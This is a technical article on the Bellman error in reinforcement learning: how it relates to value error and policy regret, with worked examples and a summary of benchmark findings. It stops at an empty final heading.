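# Bellman error and the objective a reinforcement-learning algorithm actually optimises

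## What is the Bellman error, and why is it minimised instead of the return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. The goal is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many well-known algorithms pursue this goal indirectly, by training a function to predict future reward. They train it by reducing its Bellman error, which is the difference between the function's prediction at one moment and the sum of the reward that follows and its prediction one step later. The error is named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose 1957 work on dynamic programming contains the equation that a perfect predictor satisfies.

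Engineers minimise the Bellman error because they can compute it, or something close to it, from recorded experience, although a small error has no value in itself. In *Logistic Q-Learning*, Bas-Serrano, Curi and colleagues (2021) argued that the usual squared Bellman error is a bad loss and proposed one derived from reward maximisation.

### Returns, policies and value functions

The standard model of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ as much as one received now. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns,

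$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Some authors multiply the discounted return by $1-\gamma$ to get the normalised return, which has the same scale as a single reward. The regret of a policy is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return.

A machine is either running or stopped. While it runs, its owner can operate it or sell it. Operating it pays 3, after which it keeps running with probability one half and otherwise stops for good. Selling it pays 4 and ends the business. The stopped state pays nothing. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.8$, and the machine starts in the running state. Selling at once returns 4. Always operating has an expected return $x$ that satisfies $x = 3 + 0.8 \cdot \tfrac12 x$, so $x = 5$. Always operating is therefore the optimal policy, and selling at once has a regret of 1.

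The return also has a second form, which matters when deriving losses from it. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ of a policy is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair, and the normalised return equals $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Under constant operation, the machine spends $0.2 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + \dots) = \tfrac13$ of its discounted time running, so the normalised return is $\tfrac13 \times 3 = 1$, which matches $0.2 \times 5$.

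The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses all later ones. For the policy of always operating, $Q^\pi(\text{running}, \text{operate}) = 5$ and $Q^\pi(\text{running}, \text{sell}) = 4$. People also use both names for a learned estimate, which is written $Q$ without the superscript.

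A Q-function can be turned directly into a policy. The greedy policy takes the action with the largest Q-value, and the greedy policy for the optimal Q-function $Q^*$ is optimal (Lee and Yang, 2026, *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*). A softmax policy instead chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is a temperature. If the Q-values are 5 for operating and 4 for the alternative, and the temperature is 1, the owner operates 73% of the time. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the softmax rule becomes the greedy one as the temperature falls to zero.

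### The Bellman equation and three kinds of error

A true value function has to be consistent with itself from one step to the next. The value of operating the machine must equal today's 3 plus the discounted average value of what comes next. The Bellman operator for a fixed policy performs this one-step calculation, known as a backup, on any candidate $Q$:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

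For optimal control, the operator assumes the best available action at the next state:

$$(\mathcal{T}^* Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose the estimated values are 3 for operating, 4 for selling and 0 for the stopped state. For the policy of always operating, the backup of operating is $3 + 0.4 \times 3 = 4.2$. The optimal-control backup is $3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 4.6$, because it uses the value of selling at the next step.

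$Q^\pi$ is the only function that $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ leaves unchanged, and $Q^*$ is the only one that $\mathcal{T}^*$ leaves unchanged. Applying either operator to two functions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, where $\gamma < 1$. If an operator left both functions unchanged, their largest difference would be at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it would have to be zero and the functions would be identical.

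Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, set out three errors for an estimate $Q$ of a given policy's value:

- The **Bellman error**, or Bellman residual, is $\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)$.
- The **temporal-difference (TD) error** replaces the expectation with one observed transition: $\delta = Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$.
- The **value error** is the distance from the truth: $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$.

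Let the policy be constant operation, and let the estimate for operating be 10 instead of the correct 5, with the stopped state correctly at 0. The backup is $3 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$, so the Bellman error is 3. The TD error depends on what happens. If the machine keeps running it is $10 - (3 + 8) = -1$, and if the machine stops it is $10 - 3 = 7$. The two average to 3, as they must, since the Bellman error is the expected TD error. The value error is 5. (Some authors, Bas-Serrano and colleagues among them, subtract in the other order. The sign makes no difference once one squares the error, but it does in the logistic Bellman error, their proposed loss.)

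### The case for minimising it

With a simulator or a live system, one can optimise the return directly by running each candidate policy and adding up the reward, but every change of policy then requires new experience. With only recorded data from another policy, the standard unbiased method is importance sampling, which reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely the candidate policy was to produce it. The weights multiply at every step, so the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If a coin toss chose between two actions at each step in the recorded data and the candidate policy is deterministic, about one trajectory in a million agrees with the candidate for 20 steps, and the rest get a weight of zero.

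The value error is no easier to compute, because it requires $Q^\pi$, the function the algorithm is meant to learn.

The Bellman error avoids both obstacles. It depends only on the estimate and on single steps of the environment, so fragments of many trajectories can all contribute, whichever policy produced them. By the uniqueness argument above, it is also zero at every state-action pair if and only if the value error is zero at every pair. That argument doesn't cover a Bellman error that is small but not zero, or one that is zero only on the recorded pairs.

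### Two procedures under one name

"Minimising the Bellman error" can refer to either of two procedures, and they behave quite differently.

Bellman residual minimisation means choosing the $Q$ that minimises the average of $\big(Q(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)\big)^2$. Changing $Q$ changes both sides of the Bellman equation, the prediction $Q(s,a)$ and the backup $(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)$. For the machine under constant operation, with $x$ as the estimate for operating, the loss is $(x - 3 - 0.4x)^2$, which has its minimum of zero at the correct value of 5.

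In fixed-target regression, one freezes the current function $Q_k$, computes backups from it, and fits a new function to those numbers as in ordinary regression:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\big)^2\big].$$

Repeating these steps is called fitted Q-iteration. To evaluate a given policy, that policy's next action replaces the maximum, and the method is called fitted Q-evaluation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fitted Q-iteration as supervised learning with "moving targets". Neural versions came before the deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 system that learned to play Atari games and updates its frozen copy only periodically. Economists who estimate models of human choice use the same method, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents as approximate value iteration.

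If the machine's estimate starts at 0, successive regressions for constant operation give 3, then 4.2, then 4.68, and so on towards 5. The first regression fits its target perfectly, yet the new estimate has a Bellman error of $3 - 4.2 = -1.2$. The loss in a DQN training log therefore measures the current network's Bellman error only when the network and its frozen copy coincide.

Each procedure has a drawback. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fixed-target regression can diverge even with unlimited data, exact minimisation, and a one-parameter family of functions that contains the true answer. This can happen when the family doesn't also contain, at least approximately, every intermediate backup. Residual minimisation descends a single fixed loss, so it can't diverge in this way. Lee and Yang give that stability as a reason to study it, but concede that it is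 often less efficient in practice.

In *Logistic Q-Learning*, Bas-Serrano and colleagues write DQN's update with the same $Q$ on both sides, which makes it residual minimisation. They then object that the loss is not convex in $Q$ and that its sampled version is biased. Both objections are correct for that formula. The maximum inside the backup destroys convexity. For example, if the estimate for operating is held at 10, raising the estimate for selling leaves the squared error for operating flat until the selling estimate reaches 10, and then the error starts to fall, which a convex curve can't do after a flat stretch. But with a frozen target, each regression is a convex quadratic in the values of $Q$, and noise in the targets doesn't shift its minimiser. Bas-Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that DQN's designers dealt with these problems, though they call the remedies "surface-level patches".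 The stronger objection to DQN as people run it is that it has no convergence guarantee without severe assumptions.

### The double-sampling problem

The bias in the sampled version deserves a closer look, because it is the main practical obstacle to residual minimisation. The Bellman error contains an average over next states, and the loss squares that average. A recorded transition supplies only one next state. The natural shortcut is to square the TD error instead, and *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) calls this the most naive approach, since it produces a different objective, the mean squared TD error. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, give the exact discrepancy. For a given state and action, with a deterministic reward and $V_Q(s')$ as the estimated value of the next state,

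$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \epsilon^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\big).$$

With the machine's estimate at 10, the squared TD errors are 1 and 49, which average 25, while the squared Bellman error is 9. The difference of 16 comes from the variance of the next state's estimated value. That value is 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 25, and $0.64 \times 25 = 16$.

Jiang and Xie explain that label noise in supervised regression is the same whichever predictor one tries, so it raises the whole loss without moving the minimum. Here, however, the extra term depends on the candidate function. It penalises any estimate that assigns different values to the possible next states, even when their true values differ.

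In the example, the mean squared TD error is 4 at the true value of 5, but its minimum, 2.77, is at an estimate of about 3.46. More data wouldn't correct this estimate, because the calculation already assumes exact averages. The underestimate also changes the decision, because 3.46 is less than the 4 that a sale brings, so the greedy policy sells the machine.

Fixed-target regression on the same transitions converges to 5. Its loss still includes the variance term, but the frozen function determines that term, so fitting the other function doesn't change it. DQN and the older TD algorithms similarly avoid minimising the variance term by using what *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* calls a semi-gradient update, which adjusts the prediction $Q(s,a)$ and ignores that the target depends on the same parameters.

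Residual minimisation can be kept without the bias. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the bias disappears. With a simulator, one can return to the same state and action and draw a second, independent next state. The product of the two TD errors is then an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. The name "double sampling" comes from this remedy, which Jiang and Xie trace to Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995). Recorded data rarely include a second next state drawn from the same state and action.

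The third remedy is to learn an auxiliary function. For any number $\epsilon$, the largest value of $2h\epsilon - h^2$ over all $h$ is $\epsilon^2$; with $\epsilon = 3$, the maximum is 9, at $h = 3$. Since $\epsilon$ is no longer squared, single-sample TD errors can replace it. However, this requires training two functions against each other, one to minimise the objective and the other to maximise it. If the auxiliary function is too simple, the procedure underestimates the Bellman error by an amount that Kang and Jang derive. Three decades after Baird, the problem still influences the design of algorithms. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) gives it as a reason to avoid the squared Bellman error on offline data. The paper instead multiplies the residual by a critic function, so that the residual enters the loss linearly.

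### The loss, the value error and the regret

There are now three quantities: the loss the algorithm minimises, the value error of the resulting estimate, and the regret of the policy derived from that estimate. All three can be computed for the machine. Here the loss is the mean squared TD error, and the Bellman error is included for comparison.

| Estimate for operating | Mean squared TD error (the loss) | Bellman error | Value error | Regret of the greedy policy |
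|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.46 | 2.77 | −0.92 | −1.54 | 1 |
| 5 (true value) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The estimate of 10 is the worst in the table by every measure of prediction, yet it leads to the optimal policy. Regret depends on which action has the highest estimated value, whereas the other quantities depend on the estimated values themselves.

According to Bas-Serrano and colleagues, earlier analyses of approximate dynamic programming give guarantees in terms of policy-evaluation errors, meaning errors in the learned values, while the algorithms minimise something like the squared Bellman error, which can "only serve as proxy for these errors". Their own analysis follows errors on the objective "that is actually optimized by the algorithm". It uses the optimisation error, which is the loss at the parameters found minus the lowest value the loss can take. At the estimate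 of 3.46, the optimisation error on the mean squared TD error is zero but the regret is 1, so for that loss there can be no guarantee that regret vanishes along with optimisation error. Bas-Serrano and colleagues prove such a guarantee for the logistic Bellman error. It applies to the average regret over many policy updates, under assumptions about the features and the coverage of states.

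## Does a lower Bellman error mean a more accurate value function?

A lower Bellman error does not generally mean a more accurate value function. An estimate of a fixed policy's value is exact if its Bellman error is zero everywhere, but when two estimates are imperfect, the one with the lower Bellman error can easily be less accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues gave two reasons for this. Value errors at successive steps cancel inside the Bellman error, and on a dataset with gaps, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation.

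### How value errors cancel

Write the estimate as the truth plus its value error, $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$, and substitute it into the definition of the Bellman error:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big].$$

Because $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation, its terms and the reward sum to zero. What remains is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

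So the Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the discounted value error expected at the next step. For the machine with an estimate of 10, the value error is 5 now and either 5 or 0 at the next step, with equal probability. The Bellman error is therefore $5 - 0.8 \times 2.5 = 3$, as found earlier.

The two value errors partly cancel if they have the same sign and add up if their signs differ. For example, an estimate that is too high by the same amount $c$ everywhere has a Bellman error of only $(1-\gamma)c$.

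Two value estimates can have the same average absolute Bellman error even though one is a hundred times as accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with the common discount factor of 0.99. One estimate is too high by 100 everywhere, so its Bellman error is $100 - 0.99 \times 100 = 1$. The other is wrong by 1 everywhere, and a coin toss decides the sign at each state-action pair. If the next step is deterministic, the second estimate's Bellman error has magnitude 0.01 when successive signs agree and 1.99 when they differ, which averages to 1.

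Squaring the Bellman error makes the mismatch worse. The mean squared Bellman error is 1 for the estimate that is wrong by 100 and about 1.98 for the estimate that is wrong by 1, so an algorithm that minimises it would select the less accurate estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues scale up pairs like this one to show that, for any number $C$, there are two estimates such that one has a value error larger than the other's by more than $C$ and a Bellman error smaller by more than $C$.

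This matters in practice because value errors are rarely independent between successive states. A neural network tends to give similar states similar values, and the next state usually resembles the current one.

### How far apart the two errors can be

Rearranged, the identity reads $\Delta(s,a) = \epsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$. This is the Bellman equation again, with the Bellman error in place of the reward. The value error is therefore the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet:

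$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

The Bellman error is 3 while the machine runs and 0 once it stops, so the sum is $3 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + \dots) = 5$, as expected.

Bounds in both directions follow. The sum can't exceed the largest Bellman error times $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. In the other direction, the identity limits any Bellman error to $1+\gamma$ times the largest value error. Together,

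$$\frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The value error reaches the upper limit when the estimate is off by the same amount in every state, and the lower limit when two states lead to each other and have value errors of equal size and opposite sign. At a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum Bellman error of 1 can accompany a maximum value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The maximum Bellman errors alone can therefore show that one estimate is more accurate than another only if the first estimate's error is less than 1/199 of the second's. The bound is still useful when the Bellman error is tiny everywhere, but it can't rank two estimates whose Bellman errors differ by a factor of ten.

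Fujimoto and colleagues state the same bounds for averages over the policy's discounted occupancy measure, but that version needs a correction. Their proof assumes that the distribution of states stays the same one step later, which is generally not true of a discounted occupancy measure. In a long chain of distinct states with a Bellman error of 1 at step 200 and zero elsewhere, each of the 201 states from step 0 to step 200 contributes equally to the discounted average of the value error. That average is therefore 201 times the average Bellman error, about twice the claimed maximum of 100 times. The averaged bounds do hold for a stationary distribution and for a plain average over a complete trajectory.

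The upper limit is so high because many small errors can accumulate over a long task. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives the undiscounted version for a deterministic chain of $H$ steps, where the value error at the start is exactly the sum of the Bellman errors along the way. The typical value error grows with $\sqrt{H}$ if those errors behave like weakly correlated noise with mean zero, because they partly cancel, but with $H$ if they share a sign. Over 4,000 steps with a typical Bellman error of 0.1, the value error is about 6 in the first case and 400 in the second, even though the training loss is the same.

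Comparing each estimate with a two-step backup weakens the cancellation but doesn't remove it. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* mixes one-step and two-step errors for a similar reason. With all the weight on two steps, the worst-case multiplier at a discount factor of 0.99 falls from 100 to about 50. But the estimate that is wrong by 100 everywhere still looks nearly right, because its Bellman error rises only from 1 to 1.99. According to the paper, its method doesn't remove the mismatch. The method also multiplies two importance weights when the data come from another policy, which adds variance.

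### When a transition is missing

The bounds assume that the Bellman error is known at every state-action pair the policy can reach. A dataset supplies it only for recorded pairs, but the sum above also includes pairs the policy visits later, which may not be in the dataset.

Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two states and one action. The action leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. Suppose that the dataset contains only the transition from $s_0$ to $s_1$. Choose any number $C$ and set

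$$Q(s_0) = C, \qquad Q(s_1) = C/\gamma.$$

The Bellman error on the dataset is $C - \gamma\,(C/\gamma) = 0$, but the value error at $s_0$ is $C$. This holds for every choice of $C$, so infinitely many wrong solutions have zero Bellman error on the dataset. Conversely, with $Q(s_0) = 0$ and $Q(s_1) = -C/\gamma$, the estimate at the recorded state is exactly right, but its Bellman error is $C$.

Some wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on the whole dataset whenever the policy can get from a recorded state-action pair to an unrecorded one, which is a mild condition.

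An error in the value of a state-action pair missing from the data also spreads to the pairs that lead to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with two mileage levels for an engine and two actions, keeping the engine or replacing it. The data contain three of the four state-action pairs and omit replacement at high mileage, which the target policy uses. Rawat sets the value estimate for the missing pair 10 too high and solves the Bellman equations for the other three. All three equations hold to within rounding error, but the value errors at these three pairs range from 7.36 to 9.00.

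Such gaps are normal when actions are continuous. If the recorded actions include random noise, they almost never match the action that the target policy would take in the next state, so nearly every backup uses a value estimate for a state-action pair that isn't in the data.

When an algorithm sees only features of a state and not the state itself, even unlimited data may not reveal the Bellman error. Sutton and Barto's textbook shows this by constructing environments that produce indistinguishable features and rewards but have different Bellman errors. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates the result and points out that, although the value error generally can't be measured from such data either, the same function minimises it in all the indistinguishable environments. The function that minimises the Bellman error, however, can differ between them.

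(For optimal control, even complete information may not be enough. You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, prove that for linear systems with $n$ continuous state variables, the Bellman equation has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions. Only one gives a policy that is both optimal and stable.)

### What happened on standard benchmarks

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues tested both failures on five locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including HalfCheetah (a running two-legged figure) and Humanoid. The target policies were expert policies from TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. The simulator and the policies are deterministic, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. The experimenters could also obtain the true values by resetting the simulator to any state and action and running the policy from there.

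They compared Bellman residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation with a Monte Carlo method, which regresses on the policy's observed returns and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

To isolate cancellation, they trained on a single complete trajectory of 1,000 steps from the target policy, with no relevant transition missing. On HalfCheetah the two errors ranked the methods in opposite orders:

| Method | Average absolute Bellman error | Average absolute value error |
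|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Across the five tasks, the value error was 38 to 77 times the Bellman error for residual minimisation and 0.7 to 1.5 times for Monte Carlo. Ordinary training can therefore produce ratios near both ends of the theoretical range of 0.5 to 100. For residual minimisation, plots of the errors along each trajectory showed long runs of value errors with similar size and sign, as cancellation requires. However, the order of the methods doesn't always reverse between Bellman error and value error. On the Ant task, Monte Carlo had the lowest of both errors and residual minimisation had the highest.

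For the second failure, they trained on datasets of a million transitions from noisy versions of the target policy. At noise level 0.1, for example, the behaviour policy took a uniformly random action 10% of the time and otherwise added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the average value error as a fraction of the policy's average true value.

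| Task and noise level | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
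| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah at noise level 0.1, fitted Q-evaluation had nearly 700 times the squared Bellman error of residual minimisation but about a third of the value error. It was also more accurate on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. For residual minimisation on HalfCheetah, Bellman error fell and value error rose as noise increased.

Cancellation alone can't explain these numbers. The average true value on HalfCheetah is about 1,380, so a value error of 0.36 is roughly 500 in absolute terms. By the sum formula, an average value error of 500 requires Bellman errors averaging at least 5 along the target policy's paths. The typical Bellman error on the data was only about 1.4 (the square root of 2.02), so the larger errors must lie at state-action pairs that the data don't represent.

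The figures for fitted Q-evaluation on HalfCheetah at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2 make the method look better than it was, because several of its training runs diverged and Fujimoto and colleagues removed them. The omission is harmless for their question of whether the Bellman error can mislead, but it matters to anyone using the table to compare the two algorithms. The same pattern is even stronger on Humanoid, where they don't report removing any runs.

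Fitted Q-evaluation copes better with gaps in the data because it freezes the next-step estimate during each regression, so it can lower its loss only by moving the prediction towards the backup. Residual minimisation can also lower its loss by changing the estimate at the unrecorded next action, as in the two-state example, whether or not the change is correct. In fitted Q-evaluation, a round of exact backups reduces the worst value error on the recorded pairs if the discounted error of the next-step estimates is smaller than that worst error, which depends on how well the network generalises to actions it hasn't seen. The loss of fitted Q-evaluation is no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy, though, since both had about the same correlation with the value error.

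By contrast, the estimates from residual minimisation became partly insensitive to the target policy. On noisy data, they were usually closer to the value of the behaviour policy than to that of the target policy. When Fujimoto and colleagues used it to evaluate a weaker target policy, it gave the same value as for the expert on the noisiest datasets.

### When the Bellman error does track accuracy

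The same experiments also give substantial evidence in the Bellman error's favour. For each task and algorithm, Fujimoto and colleagues measured the Bellman error and value error of 60 value functions on fresh trajectories from the target policy. The functions had been trained on datasets with different amounts of noise. For residual minimisation, the correlation between the two errors was between 0.74 and 0.99 on all five tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, after they discarded the 30% of functions with the highest Bellman errors as outliers, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks and 0.11 on Humanoid.

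The sum formula explains why this can work. Along the target policy's own trajectories, the average absolute Bellman error bounds the value error from above, so pushing it close to zero makes the value function accurate. Functions trained by the same algorithm also seem to have similar biases, which keeps the ratio between the two errors fairly stable. The result depends on which data is used to measure the errors. On data with noise level 0.1, the correlation between the two errors for residual minimisation was negative on every task, from −0.46 to −0.83.

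These conditions limit the practical benefit. Anyone who has complete trajectories from the target policy can also use Monte Carlo, which had the lowest value error on all five tasks in the single-trajectory experiment.

Some researchers still use the Bellman error as a training diagnostic. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) tracks the TD error on held-out transitions to detect overfitting, and finds that this error is generally lower for larger networks. It also notes that updating the frozen target network can change the targets on unseen transitions, so the held-out error may rise because training reduced the error on the training data. A rise in held-out error therefore doesn't by itself show that the value function has become less accurate.

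How the Bellman error is averaged also matters when the family of functions is too small to contain the true value function. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* studies small problems in which several states share the same features and so must have the same estimate. In a problem with two such states, the minimiser of the squared Bellman error was about twenty times worse than the minimiser of a Huber version, which grows only linearly for large errors. Squaring had pulled the shared estimate towards fitting one rarely visited state with a large error. On simple random walks with little feature sharing, the squared version did slightly better.

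Some theoretical results are positive, but they cover different errors. Lee and Yang list an early analysis by Sun and Bagnell showing that minimising squared Bellman errors online gives small long-term prediction errors if the updates satisfy a stability condition. Lee and Yang also list a guarantee that a small Bellman error on the sample implies a small true Bellman error, but this does not bound the value error. Huang and Jiang (2022), in *Beyond the Return*, note the same limitation in many guarantees for fitted Q-evaluation. They prove a bound on the value error under a distribution of states and actions that the user chooses. Their method adds a strongly convex term to the objective and weights the Bellman errors with a second learned function. It requires one function family to contain the true value function and the other to contain a particular weighting function. Whether a well-behaved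 weighting function exists depends on the coverage of the data.

### Tests and repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly accepted the critique and extended it to harder settings. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how errors accumulate on a combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. They compared DQN with one-step targets to DQN with 64-step targets. The TD errors were similar, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the goal. At the longest horizon, errors can accumulate over 4,096 bootstrapping steps with one-step targets, but over only 64 with 64-step targets. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. The dataset covered all states and actions evenly, so missing data can't account for the difference.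 Because this is a control task, the value errors are measured against the optimal Q-function, not that of a fixed policy.

Rawat's simulation tests the opposite extreme, where the data cover almost nothing. In a standard model of economic growth, 2,000 recorded transitions covered just 11 of 4,795 feasible state-action pairs. Over ten runs, residual minimisation reached a Bellman error on the data about 1,500 times lower than the fixed-target method did. Yet the average value error over all feasible pairs was 7.38 for residual minimisation and 7.31 for fixed targets, a difference well within chance. Rawat reads this as a reproduction of the 2022 critique, and it does show a much lower Bellman error with no gain in accuracy. But it doesn't reproduce the advantage of fixed targets. That fits the explanation above, since fixed targets help only if the network generalises to unrecorded pairs,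 and 11 pairs give it little to generalise from. Rawat's backups also used the maximum over next actions, so this is also a control problem.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take a more constructive approach. They ask less of the Bellman error: among all states with the same predicted value, the average backup should equal that prediction. This is weaker than the Bellman equation, because errors of opposite sign may cancel within a group. In exchange, one can estimate the violation from data by a regression on a single variable, the prediction itself. One can also correct it, by repeatedly regressing the backups on the original predictions.

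If every prediction is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the backups are 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. The first regression reduces the offset to 99, the second to 98.01, and after about 460 rounds it is below 1. The small initial Bellman error therefore contains enough information to remove the whole offset, given enough rounds.

The method comes with a bound on the value error, averaged over the states in the data:

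$$\|\hat v - v^\pi\| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}\big).$$

$\hat v$ is the learned value function and $v^\pi$ is the true one. $C$ is a concentrability coefficient, which grows as the states the policy later reaches differ more from those in the data. The refinement error is what remains after the best relabelling of the predictions. If the predictor gives the same value to two states whose true values are 0 and 20, no relabelling can separate them. Recalibration can reduce the calibration error, but computing the refinement error would require the true value function.

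## Does minimising the Bellman error produce a good policy?

Minimising the Bellman error guarantees a good policy only if the error becomes very small and the data cover the right state-action pairs. Otherwise a lower error can come with a worse policy. Minimising the value error instead doesn't solve the problem because, as the machine example showed, regret depends on how the estimates rank the actions, and even a very accurate estimate can rank them wrongly.

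### The ranking of actions

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, A and B. A pays 1, B pays 0.9, both lead back to the same state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Choosing A forever returns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Choosing B once and A from then on returns $0.9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.9$. The optimal Q-values are therefore 10 and 9.9. Here are two estimates of them:

| Estimate for A and B | Largest Bellman error | Largest value error | Greedy action | Regret |
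|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 59.9 | 5 | 50 | A | 0 |
| 9.94 and 9.96 | 0.096 | 0.06 | B | 1 |

The estimate (60, 59.9) adds 50 to both true values. The backup of A is $1 + 0.9 \times 60 = 55$, so its Bellman error is 5, and B has the same error. The estimate still ranks A above B, so the greedy policy is optimal. For the estimate (9.94, 9.96), the backups are 9.964 and 9.864, which gives Bellman errors of −0.024 and 0.096. But B now ranks above A by 0.02, so the greedy policy chooses B at every step, loses 0.1 in reward each time, and gets a return of 9 instead of 10.

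Such mistakes are impossible when the value estimates are accurate enough. The true values of A and B differ by 0.1, so if both value errors are below 0.05, the estimates stay in the correct order. The bound in the previous section also holds for optimal control, and it guarantees this accuracy if Bellman errors are below 0.005 everywhere. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit Farahmand with observing that such an action gap protects the greedy policy. They also cite later work showing that, with finitely many actions, regret can shrink faster than the Q-function's error as data accumulate.

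With continuous actions there is usually no gap, because actions very close to the best one are almost as good. Wang and colleagues show that regret can still shrink quickly. They start from an estimate of $Q^*$ whose largest error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ data points, and prove that the best achievable regret shrinks like

$$n^{-\min\left\{\frac{p}{2(p-q)},\;\frac{m+1}{2m}\right\}},$$

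apart from a logarithmic factor when the two exponents are equal. Here $p$ describes how the true value falls away from the best action ($p=2$ for a smooth peak), and $q$, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the estimation error varies from action to action. The exponent $m$ is larger when the policy spends more time in states where the peak is weak. With $p=2$ and $q=m=1$, regret shrinks almost like $1/n$, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error of the Q-function tenfold and the regret nearly a hundredfold. If the error isn't smooth at all ($q=0$), the advantage disappears. The theorem takes an accurate Q-function as given, and doesn't cover how to obtain one by minimising a Bellman error.

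### A bound on regret

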